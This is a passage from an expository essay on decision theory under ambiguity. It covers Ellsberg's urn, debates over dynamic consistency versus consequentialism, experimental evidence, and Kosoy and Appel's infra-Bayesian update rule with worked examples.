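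The drawback is the aversion to information described earlier. Siniscalchi defends this aversion as a form of commitment, but adds that information is still valuable in itself, so the agent must weigh what it would learn against the value of commitment. In the urn example, if the same agent could instead learn whether the ball is *red* before choosing between the two bets, it would always pick the winner. That raises the value of its choice from 2/3 to 1, so it would pay up to 1/3 to learn about red, but it would also pay to avoid learning about green.

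Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the comparison with ordinary commitment. A smoker who throws away her cigarettes is dealing with a craving that she cannot reason away, whereas the agent with the urn is dealing with its own way of thinking about uncertainty, which it could change if dissatisfied. This seems to be the best objection to planning by foresight. Siniscalchi shows that the agent manages its conflict sensibly, but doesn't explain why it should accept the conflict in the first place.

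Galanis offers a partial defence by showing that ambiguity-averse preferences are compatible with valuing information in a weaker sense. The agent may reject full information yet like some mixture of what it would choose with the news and what it would choose without it. The agent with the urn, however, fails even this test. If a share *a* of its payoff comes from red-or-green, its choice with the news, and the rest from blue-or-green, its choice without, the mixture is worth 2/3 − *a*/6. For every positive *a*, this is less than the 2/3 that blue-or-green is worth alone.

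Hanany and Klibanoff raise a different objection, which is that even an agent with foresight cannot make both of Ellsberg's choices in the two-step urn unless it is allowed to commit to them in advance.

### Giving up ambiguity aversion

Al-Najjar and Weinstein combine these difficulties into a single argument. They borrow a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after having it explained, without any new information. Ellsberg's choices seem to pass this test when considered alone. But an agent that makes them over time must let hedges it has already lost affect its decisions, be led through a series of choices to a worse outcome, pay to avoid information, or adjust its beliefs to suit its plans. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that most people would be embarrassed by any of these once they understood them, and should therefore be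 embarrassed by the original choices too.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also reject rectangularity as a solution. They take the urn's priors as given and observe that the theory works for news about red but fails for news about green, though both kinds of news are ordinary. They argue that a theory of rational choice should provide a way to respond to whatever information arrives. Epstein and Schneider can answer that the theory does cover news about green if the agent adopts the rectangular hull. But then the agent no longer makes Ellsberg's choices, which is close to what Al-Najjar and Weinstein recommend.

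They argue that so many people make those choices because they apply a good habit in the wrong setting. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can influence them, so it is wise to avoid bets with unknown odds. In an experiment nobody is manipulating the urn, but the habit persists. As evidence they cite a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy, which also tested whether people could reduce a lottery over lotteries to a single set of odds. Of the subjects who did so correctly, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of the others were averse to it. This is consistent with ambiguity aversion being a mistake, though some people may simply dislike uncertainty that comes in stages.

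Economics and Philosophy published the final version of the critique in a 2009 special issue, with several replies. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argued that an agent with no information has no good reason to choose one prior over another. An agent that picks one anyway satisfies Savage's axioms but acts on a belief it cannot justify, and they deny that this is always the more rational course. Sujoy Mukerji replied that reasonable people may find ambiguity aversion appealing, and that the models help explain economic behaviour whether or not it is rational.

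In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), Nehring agreed with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the existing models do not make Ellsberg's choices rational, but he did not return to a single prior. He proposed that a rational agent should look for robust choices, and argued that these depend on context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that every way of extending ambiguity aversion over time has an awkward consequence. But as Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler point out in their reply, the critique doesn't explain where an agent should get its single prior. When an agent knows only that the urn holds between 15 and 45 blue balls, the symmetry between blue and green suggests a prior, but most real problems have no such symmetry.

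### What people do in experiments

Experiments have tested whether people give up consequentialism or dynamic consistency when they cannot satisfy both. Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012), in *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment*, added a second stage to the three-colour urn and found that more subjects satisfied consequentialism than dynamic consistency. The difference was larger among ambiguity-averse subjects. Subjects in the experiment had to imagine receiving the new information.

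In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) gave 157 subjects in Rotterdam actual new information. Subjects first bet for a prize of €10 on a bag of 100 cards, of which 33 were red and 67 were blue or yellow in a proportion that another participant had chosen. These bets showed which subjects were averse to ambiguity.

A second bag held 200 numbered cards. The odd and even cards had the same mix of colours, again with 33 red cards in each half and an unknown split of the other 67 between blue and yellow. Subjects chose one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even. Betting on red both times won with 66 of the 200 cards. Betting on blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones won with 67, however many were blue, because both halves had the same split. The experimenters then announced whether the card was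 odd or even, which removed the hedge, and let subjects choose again. An ambiguity-averse subject who had hedged could keep to the plan or switch to red, whose odds were still known. To test consequentialism, Bleichrodt and colleagues compared this last choice with the subject's bet on the first bag, where no branch had been ruled out.

The results for the two main groups were as follows.

| Subjects | Number | Violated dynamic consistency | Violated consequentialism |
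|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity-averse | 51 | 47% | 26% |
| Ambiguity-neutral | 66 | 21% | 21% |

These figures probably overstate how often people kept to a plan for its own sake. Over a quarter of all subjects bet on red both times, although hedging gave them a known and slightly better chance of winning. They could then stay with red after the news and pass both tests without facing a conflict. If these subjects do not count as dynamically consistent, only 17.6% of the ambiguity-averse group do, close to the 14.5% that Dominiak and colleagues found. Among ambiguity-averse subjects who hedged, 77% switched to red after the news and 18% kept to their plan.

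Most people who dislike ambiguity seem to behave as prior-by-prior updating predicts, and few behave like Hanany and Klibanoff's agent. This evidence is limited even as a description of behavior, because expected winnings from a red card and a blue or yellow one differed by about five cents, which gave subjects little reason to think hard. Subjects also did not know that they would choose a second time, so the experiment cannot distinguish Siniscalchi's agent from one without foresight. A portfolio experiment, *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity*, tests for foresight by sorting subjects into those who stick to a plan, those who change it without expecting to, and those who foresee the change.

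None of this can settle how people ought to choose. Al-Najjar and Weinstein note that students often honour sunk costs and that economists respond by teaching them not to. Their own test would require an experimenter to explain the reversal to subjects and see which choice they took back: the plan, the switch or the original preference for known odds. In the experiments of Dominiak and colleagues, subjects who violated either dynamic consistency or consequentialism were less confident in their answers, which hints that they might reconsider them. But this evidence doesn't favour one property over the other, and an ambiguity-averse subject who hedges has to violate one of them.

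## The infra-Bayesian answer: carry the unrealised branches along

Hanany and Klibanoff's agent has to look back at its plan and old options each time it updates. An infra-Bayesian agent instead stores what it needs from the past in its beliefs. Alongside each prior, it keeps a running total of the value its plan would have earned under that prior on branches that did not happen. It can start from any set of priors and still carry out its plans, but its later preferences violate consequentialism.

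### What the theory is for

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed the theory as part of Kosoy's research on AI alignment, to solve a problem about learning. The usual guarantees for a Bayesian learner assume that one of its hypotheses is true. An agent in the physical world can't count on this. The world contains the agent itself, and perhaps other, more complex agents, so a full description of it would be too complex for the agent to use.

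Kosoy and Appel therefore let a hypothesis cover only part of the world. It might fix every second digit of a sequence at 0 and leave the other digits open. Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent values each policy (a plan for what to do after every possible history) by its worst case in the set. If the hypothesis is true, the agent can expect at least that value. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot that can use ordinary probabilities for how objects move, but only a set of distributions for how people behave, because people may react to what the robot did earlier.

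The priors in such a set can differ greatly in how well they predicted what the agent then sees. Suppose one prior gave an observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. Prior-by-prior updating rescales each to a total of 1, so the two count equally from then on. Kosoy and Appel wanted a dynamically consistent update that preserves the difference.

### A-measures and their update

An a-measure is a pair (m, b), where m is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and b is a nonnegative number that represents value from branches that did not happen. With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an a-measure gives an act f the value m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of m(s) · u(f(s)) over the states s.

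An infradistribution is a closed, convex set H of such pairs, and the agent values an act by the lowest m(f) + b in the set. An act that yields 0 everywhere must have value 0, and one that yields 1 everywhere must have value 1. The full definition also adds every pair that would not change the value of any act, so that two different infradistributions always give different values to at least one act. An ordinary set of priors is the special case in which every m totals 1 and every b is 0. Brittany Gelb's introduction to the theory, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, mostly covers this simpler case.

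Now suppose that an event E happens, and let g be what the agent's policy would have earned outside E. Write V(f, g) for the value, before the news, of an act that pays f on E and g elsewhere. The update changes every pair in H as follows:

1. Cut m down to E, discarding the rest.
2. Add to b the value that m gave to g outside E, and subtract V(0, g).
3. Divide both parts by S = V(1, g) − V(0, g).

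In one line,

(m, b) → ( m on E, b + m(g outside E) − V(0, g) ) / S.

The number S is the gap between the best and worst values the whole act could have, given g, so it measures how much is at stake in E. With a single prior, S is the probability of E, and the update is Bayes' rule. With many priors, the agent divides every pair by the same S, so a prior that gave E a low probability keeps a smaller m. If S is zero, the update is undefined, as Bayes' rule is for an event of probability zero.

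If V_E(f) is the value of f after the update, these steps imply

V(f, g) = V(0, g) + S · V_E(f).

Neither V(0, g) nor S depends on f, so whenever S is positive, an act that ranks higher after E also ranked higher before it. This holds for any set of priors.

### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

Kosoy and Appel illustrate the update with two possible environments. In both, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it earns 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says. The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

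| Policy | Expected value in COPY | Expected value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | **0.5** |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | **0.25** |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | **0.25** |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | **0** |

The best policy is always to say "tails". Suppose the coin then lands heads. The coin is fair in both environments, so this result is not evidence for either one. After prior-by-prior updating, "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

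The infra-Bayesian agent also counts what it would have earned by saying "tails" if the coin had landed tails. Weighted by its probability of 1/2, that branch contributes 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" now therefore yields 0 + 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, with a worst case of 0.5. Saying "heads" yields 0.5 + 0.5 and 0 + 0.25, with a worst case of 0.25. These worst cases are the same as at the start. Subtracting V(0, g) = 0.25 and dividing by S = 0.5 gives 0.5 and 0, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

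The rectangular hull removes the conflict by changing the earlier ranking to fit the later one, whereas the infra-Bayesian update changes the later ranking to fit the earlier one. The hull contains a prior under which the agent is in COPY if the coin lands heads and in REVERSE HEADS if it lands tails. Under that prior, always saying "tails" earns 0 half the time and 0.5 the other half, so its value at the start falls to 0.25, the same as matching the coin. The agent is then indifferent both before and after the flip.

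The updated preferences in this example are no longer maxmin. After heads, saying "tails" is worth 0.5 on the rescaled measure, and it would still be worth 0.5 if that answer earned only 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 1. Under maxmin with any set of priors, halving all of an act's payoffs must halve its value. Hanany and Klibanoff proved that no update rule that keeps preferences maxmin can preserve every ranking. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this result by letting the updated preferences depart from maxmin.

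### The urn after "not green"

In the urn with between 15 and 45 blue balls, the update gives these results after the agent learns that the ball is not green. The last two columns show m(f) + b for a bet on each colour.

| Green would have paid | Blue balls | m(red) | m(blue) | b | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| 1 | 30 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
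| 1 | 45 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 0 | 15 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 30 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 45 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

If green would have paid 1, the lowest values are 2/5 for red and 3/5 for blue, so the agent stays with blue-or-green. The b term preserves the hedge, because an urn with fewer blue balls had more green ones and so gets a correspondingly larger b. If green would have paid 0, the lowest values are 2/3 for red and 1/3 for blue, so the agent stays with red. The agent therefore makes both of Ellsberg's choices and carries both out. The ranking of red and blue changes where green would have paid 1/2.

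Consequentialism, the first of Epstein and Schneider's axioms, forbids this. In both cases the infra-Bayesian agent hears the same news and has the same bets left, but it chooses differently.

In return, the agent can use one set of priors for every information tree. A bet on blue-or-green is worth 2/3 at the start whichever colour the agent will hear about first. Free information can't hurt the agent, because it only adds policies to choose from. But the agent can't separate its beliefs from its goals. Two agents with the same priors and the same evidence may end up with different a-measures because they wanted different things or had different plans.

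### Two conditions called dynamic consistency

Kosoy and Appel's consistency condition covers fewer comparisons than Epstein and Schneider's. It applies to two policies that differ only after one history. If the agent prefers the first policy once that history has occurred, it must also prefer it at the start. Epstein and Schneider's axiom covers any two acts that give the same payoffs up to now, even if they differ on every branch that follows.

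An agent that satisfies both their axiom and consequentialism also satisfies the infra-Bayesian condition. If two policies differ only after heads, a consequentialist agent is indifferent between them after tails, so its preference at the start matches its preference after heads. The converse fails in the urn example.

The narrower infra-Bayesian condition would not by itself allow Ellsberg's choices. The bets on red-or-green and blue-or-green differ only if the ball is not green, so prior-by-prior updating fails even this condition. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this failure because its later ranking may depend on g.

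This dependence makes planning harder. Suppose an agent in the coin example plans always to say "heads", which is worth 0.25. Changing only its answer after heads lowers the value to 0, and changing only its answer after tails leaves it at 0.25. Changing both raises it to 0.5. An agent that checked one branch at a time would find no improvement and might keep the inferior plan. Epstein and Schneider's agent doesn't have this problem, because every suboptimal plan has some single change that improves it. The infra-Bayesian agent has to compare whole policies in advance, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to this requirement in rules that depend on a plan.

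### How new is the update?

For a fixed g, the infra-Bayesian ranking after E is the one Gilboa and Schmeidler studied in 1993, with g in place of their fixed act h.

The theories differ in where the fixed act comes from. Gilboa and Schmeidler choose it without regard to the agent's plan. As Pires explains, they think setting h to the best prize suits a pessimist, who updates as if disappointed that E occurred. Kosoy and Appel set g to what the agent's own policy would have earned, which makes the agent keep its plans. Machina had argued in 1989 that an agent's later preferences should depend on what its own plan offered on the branches that did not happen.

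When Kosoy and Appel presented the theory in 2020, they listed the extra data in a-measures, and the consistent update it allows, among the innovations they had not found elsewhere. Kosoy later acknowledged that the correct rule appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper, as a rule about preferences between actions, and said the main novelty was combining sets of priors with reinforcement learning theory. That correction seems fair, since neither the ranking nor the use of the agent's own plan was new.

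A-measures give the agent beliefs that it can keep updating and can combine. Updating on two pieces of news in turn, with g held fixed, gives the same result as updating once on both. The agent can also put ordinary probabilities on several hypotheses, each an infradistribution. After E, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by that hypothesis's S and rescales, so the stakes replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule. A hypothesis under which disaster follows whatever the agent does has an S of zero and drops out. The possibility of an unavoidable meteor strike therefore doesn't affect the agent's choices, even though it reasons by worst cases.

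### Where rectangular sets come back

Appel and Kosoy study an agent that acts over many rounds. Each hypothesis assigns every action a closed, convex set of distributions over what the agent may observe. In each round, nature can pick any distribution in the set for the action taken. Its choice can change from round to round and can depend on everything that has happened so far.

A hypothesis of this kind is rectangular. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the hypothesis contains every prior whose one-step-ahead probabilities are allowed after every history, which is how Epstein and Schneider build a rectangular set. (They also require every prior to give every event positive probability, which Appel and Kosoy do not.) The ambiguous random walk is one such hypothesis. Prior-by-prior updating is dynamically consistent within a rectangular hypothesis, but there is nothing to learn, because nature's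 past choices don't limit its next one.

An agent learns by weighing several hypotheses, and putting a prior over them generally destroys rectangularity. Suppose an agent will see two coin flips and gives probability 1/2 to the coin being fair and 1/2 to nature choosing each result freely. The chance of heads on the first flip is then at least 1/4, and after heads, the chance of a second heads is between 1/6 and 5/6. But no prior in the set combines the lowest chance of a first heads with the lowest chance of a second. The chance of a first heads is 1/4 only if a free nature would never produce heads on that flip. A first heads can then only come from the fair coin, so the chance of a second is 1/2.

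The missing combination matters when the agent compares a bet that pays 1 on two heads with one that pays 1/5 if the first flip is heads.

| When the agent evaluates them | Bet on two heads | Payment of 1/5 after heads |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/8 | 1/20 |
| After heads, prior by prior | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| After heads, infra-Bayesian update | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| At the start, under the rectangular hull | 1/24 | 1/20 |

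Prior-by-prior updating reverses the agent's choice. With the hull, the agent prefers the payment from the start. With the infra-Bayesian update, it keeps the bet, because both options could have been worthless under the hypothesis that nature is free. That hypothesis has an S of zero and drops out, leaving only the fair coin. So a single infra-Bayesian hypothesis may already meet Epstein and Schneider's condition, but an agent learning which hypothesis holds will usually need a different update or a larger set.

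Appel and Kosoy look for algorithms with low regret under every hypothesis in a class, however nature behaves within it, so they don't need a prior over hypotheses. A hypothesis's guarantee is the best worst-case reward per round under it, and regret is how far the agent's total reward falls short of that guarantee times the number of rounds. In two kinds of problem, they prove that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If several hypotheses are true at once, the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the highest of their guarantees.

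### Why defer to an earlier self?

An early critic of the COPY example asked why the agent's past self should prevail. After heads, the present self is indifferent between the two answers, and the critic did not see why that was a mistake. The critic also proposed a stronger case, in which saying "heads" after heads earns 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 0. Matching the coin is now worth 0.3 at the start, still less than 0.5, so the infra-Bayesian agent says "tails". But after heads, "heads" guarantees at least 0.1 while "tails" might earn nothing, so the agent gives up a guaranteed gain for the sake of a branch it knows did not happen.

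Kosoy replied that Bayesians face the same question. Priors are subjective, so one could also ask why today's beliefs should follow from yesterday's by Bayes' rule. If the past self could enforce its view, it would make an ordinary Bayesian use Bayes' rule and an agent with many priors use the infra-Bayesian rule. Kosoy added that regret bounds measure a learning algorithm's performance from the standpoint of its prior, so an algorithm built to meet them should stay consistent with that standpoint. Kosoy allowed exceptions, such as when the present self has done calculations that the past self had not.

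The comparison with Bayesians is weaker than it looks, because a Bayesian who follows the old plan also does what seems best given only the branches that remain, and so gives up nothing by its current judgment. In the critic's example, deferring to the old plan means giving up the guaranteed 0.1. The argument from regret is better, because it applies to a designer who wants good results over many decisions. If the agent faced the original coin problem a thousand times without learning its rewards, always saying "tails" would guarantee an expected total of 500, against 250 for matching the coin. The branch that the agent loses on one flip comes up on another, so the argument gives much less support to deferring in a choice that occurs only once.

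Some decision theorists would defer even then. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for a small sum, and on heads it pays the agent a large one, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Before the toss, the agent would want to be someone who pays. A Bayesian who updates on tails sees only a loss and refuses. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* counts a repeated version of this problem among the cases where infra-Bayesian agents do well and standard decision theories fail. A reader who thinks the agent should refuse in a single encounter will not accept the case as evidence for the infra-Bayesian update.

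Kosoy has since questioned how much the update matters. When someone suggested that the theory had to go beyond ordinary sets of priors to get a good update rule, Kosoy doubted that the rule had been necessary and said that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice. Kosoy was also unsure how general infradistributions needed to be. The 2025 paper fits that assessment, since Appel and Kosoy define its beliefs as closed, convex sets of distributions, with no b.
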